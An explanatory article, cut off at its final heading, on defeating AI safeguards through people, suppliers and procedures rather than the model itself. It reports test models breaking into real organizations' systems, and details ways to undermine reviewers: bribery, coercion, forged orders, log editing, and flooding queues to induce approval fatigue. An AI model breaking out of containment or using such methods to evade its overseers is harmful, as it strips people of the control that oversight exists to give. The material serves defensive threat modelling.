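# Attacks on AI systems through the organization around the model

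## What is an attack on the organization around an AI model?

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day its developer, Anthropic, announced that only a limited number of companies would get it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly got in partly through that person's access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026). Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating.

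An organizational attack is a deliberate attempt to defeat an AI system's safeguard through the people, procedures or suppliers it depends on. The attacker may know almost nothing about how the model works. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep the system's behaviour or use within intended limits. Some safeguards are in the software, such as training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, or filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Others are human, such as an employee who reads suspicious conversations. Software safeguards also depend on people, who write the rules, label the examples, set the filter's threshold and decide who may use the model without the filter.

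Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access, information or approval. The classic example is a phone call from someone pretending to work in IT. An insider is anyone with legitimate access, including a contractor or executive, who misuses it or is made to misuse it by someone else. An exception procedure is an approved way to bypass a normal safeguard, such as account recovery or the process for emergency government requests for user data. OpenAI received 28 such requests in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

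A trust boundary is a point where information or a request passes between parties with different rights, such as when a customer's complaint reaches an employee who can unlock accounts. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, count the right to intervene in an AI system among those rights. They therefore also place a trust boundary between the people who oversee a model and the managers who can give them instructions.

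### One request, from user to outcome

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help planning violence against a particular person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens to such a request in ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes similar layers of safeguards. Both are the companies' own accounts of how the process should work.

The model's safety training is the first check on the request. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to keep answering historical or factual questions about it. People decide where to draw that line. Anthropic has outside specialists in terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health test its usage policy for weaknesses, and their findings shape the training. It also uses a small number of outside vendors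 to develop its models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The industry's suppliers include data vendors, which are companies that provide training data or people who write, label or grade it. A refusal therefore depends on the honesty and competence of people who did their work long before the user made the request.

Anthropic also uses an automatic filter made up of classifiers, which are versions of Claude that each check for a particular kind of violation during the conversation. When one flags a violation, the system can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The filter relies on the engineers who configure it and on a rule about whose traffic it covers. It also relies on other businesses, because many people use a model through another company's product. Anthropic's *API Safeguards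 Tools* advises those companies to warn or suspend repeat offenders themselves, and lets them choose whether to pass on the user IDs that would help Anthropic pinpoint a violation. Some abuse is discovered only because an outsider reports it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp began an investigation into a Cambodia-based scam ring.

When the filter flags a conversation, the conversation goes to a human reviewer, someone who checks an AI system's outputs, users or changes and intervenes when needed. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because a classifier may detect a signal but miss the intent. They can find a violation, escalate the case, or dismiss it as low risk, and a dismissal normally closes the case. This step therefore relies on the reviewer's attention. It may also rely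 on another firm's staff, since OpenAI (2026) reserves the right in its privacy policy to share personal data with vendors that provide "support and safety monitoring services". At Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, the step also relies on a manager, because Microsoft lets authorized employees read flagged prompts only from secured workstations and only after a team manager approves the request.

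An escalation procedure covers rare, serious cases. It sets when a problem passes to someone with more authority, and to whom. OpenAI investigates such cases further and rates the danger using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones, and the company notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. The outcome depends a great deal on how a threshold is worded and who applies it.

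The last step is account action, in which OpenAI bans the user, looks for the same person's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal, and someone must then judge the appeal. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly one for every thirty appeals. The totals do not separate bans that were mistakes from any that were overturned only because the user told a persuasive story.

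### Three routes to the same harm

An attacker who wants the forbidden help could try to alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, until it no longer refuses. That takes some technical skill and either a copy of the weights or the power to change them. The attacker could instead look for a prompt that gets past both the model's training and the filter. The remaining route is to get an authorized person to switch something off or approve something. In that case the weights are intact, the prompt can be plain, and no filter malfunctions, because somebody has removed it or granted an exemption from it.

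Companies have good reasons to turn off some safeguards for certain users. Microsoft does no human review of flagged content for customers it has approved for "modified abuse monitoring". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company gives cybersecurity evaluators and some early-access partners models with reduced safeguards because nobody can measure what a model can do while a classifier keeps blocking it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models running without the usual classifiers and monitoring broke into the systems of three real organizations during tests. Anthropic judged that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked this behaviour. If that is right, the decision about who gets models with reduced safeguards matters about as much as the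 classifier does.

The routes also leave different traces. An attacker who hunts for a working prompt usually fails many times first, and those failures can be detected. An improper approval, however, looks like any other approval. Ditz and colleagues point out that when someone steals credentials, the system can't distinguish the thief's actions from the work of the oversight staff. They add that a bribed or coerced member of that staff who can edit the logs can hide the forbidden operation afterwards.

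Five parts of the organization lie open to this kind of approach.

| Target | Its part in the safeguard | The trust that an attacker exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | Check flagged conversations, users and changes | That the reviewer is attentive, honest and free to refuse |
| Escalation procedure | Brings serious cases to someone with authority | That the claimed urgency and rank are real, and that the case reaches the right desk |
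| Suppliers | Provide data, labels, testing, software and staff | That the supplier guards its access as well as the developer would |
| Insiders | Hold the access needed to run or change the system | That people use legitimate access only for its purpose |
| Moderation and support | Handle reports, appeals and account recovery | That the person asking is who they claim to be, and that the story is true |

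The rows overlap. The forum member with the contractor's job, in the Mythos case, would belong under both suppliers and insiders.

### Attack, accident and poor judgement

A safeguard can fail in any of these places without an attack. An attack requires somebody who deliberately tried to make the safeguard fail. In an accident, nobody wanted it to fail, and the people in charge did not know that it was failing. In a case of poor judgement, a person with authority had the relevant facts and still made a bad decision, though nobody had deceived or pressured them.

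The break-ins during Anthropic's tests were accidents in this sense. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had built closed practice environments in which a model must find a hidden piece of information by breaking into fictional machines. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Models then broke into real systems by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in an evaluation that Irregular had also built. Although the models attacked outside systems, no person had set out to defeat the containment, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt by the models to escape it in the first three incidents it reported.

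A disputed example of poor judgement is OpenAI's handling of the ChatGPT account of the suspect in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. An automated system had flagged the suspect's conversations about gun violence months earlier, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Management decided against it and blocked the account. A spokesperson said the activity had not met the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

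Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege instead that the company's own investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them, as OPB reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Nobody tricked OpenAI into staying silent in either version. If the plaintiffs are right, the fault lies in the decision to overrule the investigators, whereas OpenAI's version leaves only its threshold for telling the police open to criticism. The suspect came closer to an attack by opening a second account after the ban, which OpenAI says it learned of only after the shooting. Opening a new account to get around a ban deliberately evades a safeguard, even if no employee has to be deceived.

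Accidents still count as evidence, because an attacker could exploit the weaknesses they reveal. Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August. Neither of the two affected organizations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. Anthropic later conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which a partner had built in these cases. A malicious employee at a testing firm could have given a model internet access by doing deliberately what somebody there, or at Anthropic, did by mistake.

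Another, less conspicuous failure at Anthropic supports the same inference. Automated monitors flagged faults in some of the simulated tasks used to train its models, but human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. An attacker who had planted such a flaw would have wanted reviewers to dismiss the warnings.

An accident shows that an opening existed, but it is weak evidence about whether an outsider could have found it. It is also a poor guide to how often attacks would happen, because attackers choose their timing and targets. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. That is evidence against models constantly escaping its tests, but it has little bearing on openings that no model has yet used.

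### Two hard cases

Suppose a worker at a data vendor deliberately mislabels examples so that the model learns to treat some dangerous request as harmless. The damage ends up in the model's weights, but the worker never touched them. The developer's own training run changed them, using labels the developer trusted because a supplier had delivered them, so the case counts as an organizational attack. Ditz and colleagues instead class poisoning through the supply chain as tampering with the AI system, and they put the bribery and coercion of oversight staff under a separate heading. They group attacks by what happens to the system, whereas the definition of an organizational attack depends on whose trust the attacker abused, so one event can fit both descriptions.

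Planting poisoned text on a public website should not count as an attack on the organization if a developer's software collects the text along with millions of other pages. No supplier has vouched for the text, and probably no employee has looked at it. If the term covered this case, it would cover nearly all data poisoning.

A case in which someone lies to an AI support agent is harder to classify. Suppose the agent can restore access to an account but is allowed to do so only for the rightful owner. That rule is a safeguard because it limits the agent's behaviour. A stranger lies to the agent, and it restores access. Strictly speaking, this is not social engineering, which requires deceiving a person, and what the stranger typed was a prompt.

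One way to tell whether an attack is organizational is to imagine a human clerk in the model's place at the support desk, with the same rules and powers. If the lie would have worked on the clerk, the attack is organizational, because the weakness is a procedure that accepts a story in place of proof. If it worked only because the message contained text designed to confuse a language model, it was a prompt attack, even though it targeted a support desk. Some cases will fall in between, because a tired clerk would accept some stories that a careful one would reject.

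## How can human oversight be analysed as a target?

Security engineers look for weak points in software by drawing up a threat model, a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it and how. Ditz and colleagues did the same for human oversight, the work of the people who watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong, in a paper that first appeared in September 2025 and which they later revised. They complain that oversight researchers have mostly studied whether reviewers are good at catching errors, and have paid little attention to people who might want the reviewers to fail.

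One method treats human oversight as if it were a computer application. The analyst draws a diagram of its parts, marks where information passes between them, lists what an attacker could damage, and then works through a standard catalogue of threats.

### The parts of an oversight process

Ditz and colleagues represent human oversight in a data flow diagram, which shows who sends what to whom. It has six parts: the users, the AI system, the oversight staff, the IT system on which the staff inspect the AI's work, the staff's superiors, and an external advisory board. They apply the diagram to an eye clinic, where a scanner takes images of a patient's retina and AI software suggests a diagnosis and a treatment. The patients are users. The doctors are both users, because they rely on the suggestions, and oversight staff, because they decide whether a suggestion is right. Their superiors are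 a chief physician and a business director. The advisory board corresponds to the national bodies that supervise clinics and sometimes issue binding guidelines.

Most of the arrows in the diagram run both ways. The AI system sends its findings to the doctor, who can ask it for further images. The doctor sends reports to superiors, who send back work instructions. The advisory board only sends guidelines. Patients also talk to the doctor directly, and Ditz and colleagues count that consultation as an important oversight signal. It gives the doctor evidence that has not passed through the AI system.

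Of the diagram's five trust boundaries, the one between staff and their superiors is the easiest to overlook. Employees normally act on a manager's instruction without checking its source. In this model, the instruction is an input like any other, which an outsider might forge or a corrupt manager might send. The alleged overruling of OpenAI's investigators in the Tumbler Ridge case went through this channel, and someone impersonating an executive would also use it.

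An attacker can enter through the users' contact with the AI system, the staff's login, or the superiors. The clinic has five entry points instead of three, because patients and the doctors who operate the scanner reach the AI system in different ways, and the clinic's own network adds another.

### Four conditions that an attacker can break

In security engineering, an asset is anything that needs protecting. Ditz and colleagues list some assets that would appear in any threat model, such as login credentials, users' data and the availability of the system, and four that describe the reviewer. These four come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a philosophical account in which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

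Epistemic access means knowing enough to decide well. This includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. An attacker can destroy this access by technical means, intercepting the information on its way from the AI system to the reviewer and altering it so that a bad output looks normal. Lying to staff can work equally well. In one of Ditz and colleagues' examples, the attacker poses as a technician from the AI provider and convinces the staff that certain accurate warnings on their screens are only a bug, so they ignore them.

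Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, that may require a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", controls that appear to work but change nothing, such as a broken stop button. An attacker can create one by intercepting the reviewer's commands and sending back a false confirmation. This is worse than a visible breakdown, because a reviewer who knows that a control is broken can call for help. An insider can also reduce causal power more slowly, for example by rewriting the policy on how staff respond to a malfunction, or by moving people to other work until too few remain to intervene.

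A reviewer has self-control if they can choose any of the actions open to them and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give mostly mundane examples of losing it, such as a lack of sleep or a job watching self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that anybody's mind would wander. An attacker can take self-control away deliberately through coercion. A reviewer under threat may see exactly what is wrong and have a working stop button within reach, but still not press it. Impersonating a senior manager is a milder version of the same attack, since staff may follow a credible order against their own judgement.

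A reviewer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risks that the job exists to reduce. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admission system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A bribe can similarly corrupt an honest reviewer. Ditz and colleagues add that a malicious insider may not need to bribe anyone, because a manager can reward staff for letting things through or make them too afraid to report problems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study of how to design oversight jobs, concedes that designers may be unable to stop reviewers with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating work makes good intentions more likely. It seems plausible that motivating work would counter boredom, but much less plausible that it would counter a large bribe.

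Effective oversight requires all four conditions, so an attacker has to undermine only one, and may not need to undermine it completely. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and a reviewer who is somewhat less informed or less free may not be effective enough for a particular job.

The four conditions also help determine who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. On their account, a reviewer whom an attacker has deceived, cut off or threatened is not responsible for the resulting harm, while a reviewer who took a bribe is. The log may show the same approval under the same name in each case, so an organization that reads only the log could easily punish a victim of the attack as an accomplice.

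### Six threats to an eye clinic

Once they have the diagram and the assets, Ditz and colleagues use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of the six classes of threat it covers. An analyst considers whether each class could apply to each part of the diagram.

| Threat class | What the attacker does | Conditions at risk, according to Ditz and colleagues |
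|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Obtains and uses another person's credentials | Self-control |
| Tampering | Maliciously modifies a system | Epistemic access |
| Repudiation | Carries out a prohibited operation and can deny it | All four |
| Information disclosure | Reads files or data in transit without permission | None |
| Denial of service | Keeps legitimate users from a system | Epistemic access, causal power |
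| Elevation of privilege | Gains more rights than the system's owner granted | Causal power |

The eye clinic case includes one example of each. In the spoofing example, the attacker sends a doctor an ordinary phishing email that seems to come from the clinic's IT support and asks for the login that staff use to work from home. If the doctor provides it, the attacker can get into the clinic's network, and probably into the oversight IT system, which holds every patient's scans.

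In the tampering example, the attacker needs no access to a computer. A patient wears contact lenses that change the AI's result but that neither the staff nor the scanner can detect. The doctor then reviews an output that the attacker has shaped, and everything on the screen appears to be in order.

Ditz and colleagues' example of repudiation is a patient who plugs a malicious device into the computer in the consulting room. The example is a poor fit, since they describe the outcome as a successful tampering attack. In ordinary security usage, repudiation means that culprits can deny what they did because no reliable record ties them to it. The bribed employee who edits the logs is a much better example.

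In the information disclosure example, a hospital short of staff often leaves patients alone in the consulting room, so an attacker posing as a patient can copy data from the doctor's computer. The table lists no condition of effective oversight for this class, which is right for the theft itself. But Ditz and colleagues list staff credentials among the assets at risk from disclosure, so an attacker could use stolen credentials in a spoofing attack that does damage the oversight.

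In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker disables the clinic's IT with a flood of network traffic or with ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays. The retinal scanner can run in isolation, so the clinic can keep examining emergency patients, but the doctors can no longer oversee the results effectively. Ditz and colleagues make the same point about cloud-based AI systems whose reviewers work elsewhere. An attacker can cut off the reviewers while the AI keeps running. A safer design would stop the AI too, although in an emergency ward that might do more harm than running it without oversight.

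Elevation of privilege begins with the scanner, which is allowed to save images to the clinic's central storage but not to read anything there. An attacker who gets malicious software into the scanner and finds a flaw in the storage system might extend that permission to data the scanner was never meant to reach.

Four of the six examples require somebody to be physically present in the clinic, and only the phishing email works by getting a member of staff to do something. This is partly because the case chosen is a clinic, where patients come and go. The six classes also apply to a company whose reviewers read flagged conversations on secured workstations, but with no patients on site, it would need its own examples.

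### Where bribery and coercion fall

Phishing fits easily under spoofing. Ditz and colleagues address bribery and coercion under repudiation, where they recommend anti-bribery policies and training in resisting coercion. Repudiation is the only class for which they list fitting intentions as at risk.

This placement is awkward, probably because STRIDE's inventors wrote it for software products, which cannot be bribed. A reviewer who has taken a bribe logs in under their own name, so there is no spoofing. They need no new rights and might not modify anything. If they delete a log entry afterwards, repudiation is a reasonably good description of what they did.

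But suppose the reviewer only dismisses a flagged conversation as low risk, which reviewers at OpenAI are allowed to do. The dismissal is not a prohibited operation, the reviewer has no reason to deny it, and the log is complete and accurate. None of the six classes covers a permitted decision that someone makes for a corrupt reason or under coercion.

The original version of the paper handled this better. Ditz and colleagues gave separate headings to social engineering, coercion, bribery and insider threats, and named the conditions each one attacks. For example, coercion removes self-control and bribery corrupts intentions. STRIDE makes the analysis more systematic, and security teams already know how to use it. An analyst who wants to cover people as well as machines should probably keep both lists and ask which of the four conditions an attacker could take away from each person in the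 diagram.

### What a fuller model would add

The model is conceptual. Ditz and colleagues reason from the diagram to possible attacks, and they present no incident data and no test of a working oversight team. They call their list a starting point and leave practitioners to estimate how easy each threat would be to carry out and how much damage it would do. The model can help a company find attack routes it had not thought of, but it does not show whether bribery is a more pressing danger than phishing, or how often anyone has tried either against the people who oversee an AI system.

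A more specific gap is that the paper does not cover attacks on reviewers' attention. Its denial-of-service class covers networks and computers, and the remedies that Ditz and colleagues list for it are network management and intrusion detection. An attacker could instead overwhelm the reviewers with harmless cases while every server runs normally. The paper comes closest to this when it describes an insider who deliberately understaffs the oversight team, but that attacker reduces the number of reviewers rather than increasing the number of cases.

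According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Approval fatigue occurs when people have confirmed so many requests that they stop reading them. Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it on purpose. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a reviewer programmed to tire, and this reviewer let more harmful actions through as the attacker added harmless ones. Experiments with people are needed to learn how real reviewers behave under such a load.

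Sterz and colleagues' list of causes of poor oversight could help to fill this gap. It includes exhaustion, time pressure and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking). An attacker could deliberately bring about several of these conditions, although Sterz and colleagues did not have attackers in mind. They also point out that requiring reviewers to file a report after every override may discourage them from overriding the system at all. A malicious manager could introduce such a requirement and present it as good record-keeping.

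*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three requirements for a reviewer to notice a problem: the relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must detect it and interpret it correctly. A flood of harmless cases makes available information harder to detect, while a persuasive false explanation distorts the reviewer's interpretation. OWASP (2025), a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats such deception as a separate threat class, "human-agent trust exploitation", in which an AI agent's polished explanation misleads an operator into approving something harmful. Epistemic access, as Ditz and colleagues use the term, covers all three requirements, so an analyst may confirm that warnings reach the screen without checking whether the reviewer detects them and interprets them correctly.

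The diagram also has no place for suppliers, such as the company that built the clinic's AI software or the contractors who maintain it. Ditz and colleagues treat the supply chain mainly as a question of components, and recommend that developers keep a list of what each AI product contains. Their own example of the false technician shows that such a list is not enough. The trick works because the staff expect to hear from the AI provider, but the provider does not appear in the diagram, so it has no arrow for the call and no trust boundary that would alert the analyst to it. The contractor's employee in the Mythos case would be missing from the diagram as well. The OWASP list, as given in Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025), does include a class for supply-chain vulnerabilities, but it covers threats to AI agents, and a company could not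 use it to find out which of its suppliers' employees can reach its reviewers.

A fuller diagram would also need more than one group of oversight staff. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs, such as a radiologist who changes an AI-written report. In the systemic layer, developers and others watch for patterns across many cases and may retrain the system. Compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. An attacker gains more reach by corrupting a developer, who can change how the system handles every patient, than by corrupting a radiologist, who can spoil one report at a time. The layers also differ in what they can detect. If an attacker influences a few decisions each week, none may look suspicious alone, and only someone who studies the totals has much chance of noticing.

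Splitting oversight among several people can leave no one taking responsibility. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers. An attacker could increase it by leading each overseer to believe that the other had checked. The eye clinic has the opposite problem, because one doctor both uses the AI and oversees it. Ditz and colleagues note that such a doctor may neglect the oversight if doing it properly would expose the doctor's own medical error. An outsider who learned of the error could use it to threaten the doctor.

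Finally, a diagram of normal operation omits cases that get no human review. Microsoft has exempted some customers from it, and for them the arrow from the AI system to the reviewer does not exist. An attacker who got such an exemption by deception would not need to mislead, tire, threaten or bribe any reviewer, and an analyst who checked every arrow in the diagram would find nothing wrong. To cover this attack, the diagram would also have to show the people who grant exemptions and the evidence they accept.

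## Why do human reviewers approve what they should stop?

Reviewers sometimes approve harmful outputs even when nobody has bribed, threatened or deceived them. They may defer to the machine, overlook a problem because they rarely see it, get tired, or hurry because the queue is long. An attacker who understands these tendencies can exploit them without corrupting anyone. The effects vary widely between tasks, and the best evidence on fatigue contradicts the usual account.

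### Deferring to the machine

People may show automation bias because they overlook signs of an error or because they believe the system's judgement is better than their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

The review's main example is an experiment with 2,784 participants, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bias in the Loop*. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to decide whether a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. About half of the participants only had to mark an error, while the others also had to type in the correct figure.

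That small extra effort led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures. Their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% in the other group, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. This trade-off is still bad for a safeguard, since accepting a harmful output usually does more harm than rejecting a harmless one. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Among the 1,230 people who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who liked AI missed more errors than the sceptics did.

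The type of error mattered much more than the bonus. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a confused digit, but only 31% of errors they could recognize only by understanding the task's rules. An attacker who knows the reviewers' rules would therefore do better with a subtle violation than with a sloppy one. Building trust first may be less useful, because when Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, this hardly affected how people judged the other seven. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which early experience of a system strongly shaped later behaviour, so three examples may be too few.

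Every participant in the previous experiment saw AI suggestions, so it cannot show how the suggestions affected people's judgement. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers with and without help from a language model. The help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, so deferring to the model was sensible on balance. But when physicians had been right on their own and the model gave wrong advice, they kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. They resisted 92% of the wrong advice that came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the wrong advice that came with one. An attacker who can shape a model's output can probably add a citation to it too.

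Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI output. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI ratings, and 12 of the 40 ratings were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

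### Looking for something rare

Nearly everything a safety reviewer sees is harmless. People looking for something rare tend to conclude too often that it isn't there, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. One group worked through 12 blocks of 80 images in which only 10% of the cells were cancerous. These students knew the proportion in advance and had practised with feedback, but they still missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

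Having several reviewers vote helps only if each one is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose each reviewer has a 48.9% chance of recognizing a cancerous cell, and they err independently. A majority of three then recognizes it 48.4% of the time, and a majority of seven only 47.6%. Epping and colleagues also found that adding votes increased the misses in the students' real answers.

The voting rule affects how many harmful outputs reviewers miss. If one objection were enough to stop an output, two independent reviewers who each missed half of the harmful cases would together miss only a quarter, but they would raise more false alarms. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the rarity of harmful cases biases both reviewers toward approval.

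Some remedies work better than voting. In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images, 290 participants looked for cancerous cells in unlabelled images, 20% of which showed one. They also received feedback on test images mixed in with the unlabelled ones. When half of the test images were cancerous, instead of 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Another remedy was to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, then correct for the participants' tendency to guess too low. With nine judgements per image, the combined labels missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% for yes-or-no votes.

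### Fatigue

The idea that attention fades quickly goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. In later laboratory tests, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their performance fell after half an hour. Rules requiring regular breaks for airport baggage screeners are based on this research.

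*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same decline in real work. It used data on 1,069,566 women and 360 experts from the English screening programme, in which two experts independently examine each woman's mammograms. Cancer detection did not fall during runs of up to 200 consecutive cases, which for most of the experts meant more than two hours without a proper break. False alarms became less common. The share of women the experts recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case, while the average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds.

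The experts also did well at finding rare cases. The programme found 8,761 cancers at screening, and symptoms revealed another 2,046 within three years. The experts therefore found about four-fifths of the cancers, although only about one woman in a hundred had the disease. The students had missed half of the cancerous cells even when one cell in ten was cancerous. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but training and real consequences probably help a great deal.

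The mammography experts chose their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. A content reviewer with a quota may not be able to do either, so the result doesn't show that such reviewers never tire. But it does cast doubt on a popular way to detect tiredness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends watching for shorter reviews and for reviewers who disagree with the machine less often. The mammography experts also became faster and raised fewer alarms as a session went on, yet they found just as many cancers.

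### Pressure to keep pace

Time pressure, unlike tiredness, can affect a fresh reviewer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts judged tissue samples with AI advice, sometimes under time pressure. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. With only 38 cases, the finding is suggestive at best.

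This invented example shows how an attacker could create that pressure. A company handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers spend two minutes on each flag, so a day's flags take about 336 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. An attacker then adds 5,000 false reports about harmless conversations to the same queue.

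| | Normal day | With 5,000 false reports |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 95 | 95 |
| False flags from the filter | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| False reports from the attacker | 0 | 5,000 |
| Items to review | 10,094 | 15,094 |
| Share of items that are harmful | 0.94% | 0.63% |
| Time per item for 42 reviewers | 2 minutes | about 1.3 minutes |

The filter in this example is good, yet even on a normal day fewer than one flag in a hundred points to a harmful conversation. Harmless conversations are so numerous that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the harmful ones. Reviewers are therefore already looking for a rare target before any attack, and the attacker makes this problem worse and cuts their time per item by a third.

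The company could require reviewers to spend two minutes on each item, but about 5,000 items would then remain unread at the end of the day. If reviewers worked through the queue in random order, the unread items would include about 32 of the 95 harmful conversations. The company could instead bring in 21 more reviewers. The attack takes little effort by comparison, since the false reports equal only half a percent of the day's conversations but increase the workload by half. A filter whose false-flag rate rose from 1% to 1.5% would do the same damage without an attack.

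The example does not show how many harmful conversations a reviewer would miss in 1.3 minutes. The median time for a woman's mammograms was only 36 seconds, but a long conversation may take more reading than an image. *Oversight Has a Capacity* concludes from a simulation that sending every action to a human can be less safe than sending fewer. That result assumes that each item tires the reviewer, which the mammography data do not support for experts who set their own pace. A weaker version of the conclusion holds without fatigue, because the reviewer has a fixed number of minutes for everything in the queue.

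### What happened when a company doubled its output

More volume does not always ruin review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

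Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The total volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though it should have risen if overload had ruined the reviews. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

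This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that people can review twice as much as before, because much of the checking moved to machines. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half.

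Reversion rates also miss undetected defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they cover only a short period, according to He and colleagues. A change is reverted only after somebody notices a problem, so an attacker's change that was meant to lie dormant would have counted as a success. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories.

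Human scrutiny of code has fallen at other organizations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, before the AI tools were in use. The figure was 46% for changes with no trace of AI, so scrutiny also fell for code that people apparently wrote themselves. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said that more changes needed review since AI-written ones had become common.

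### Oversight on paper

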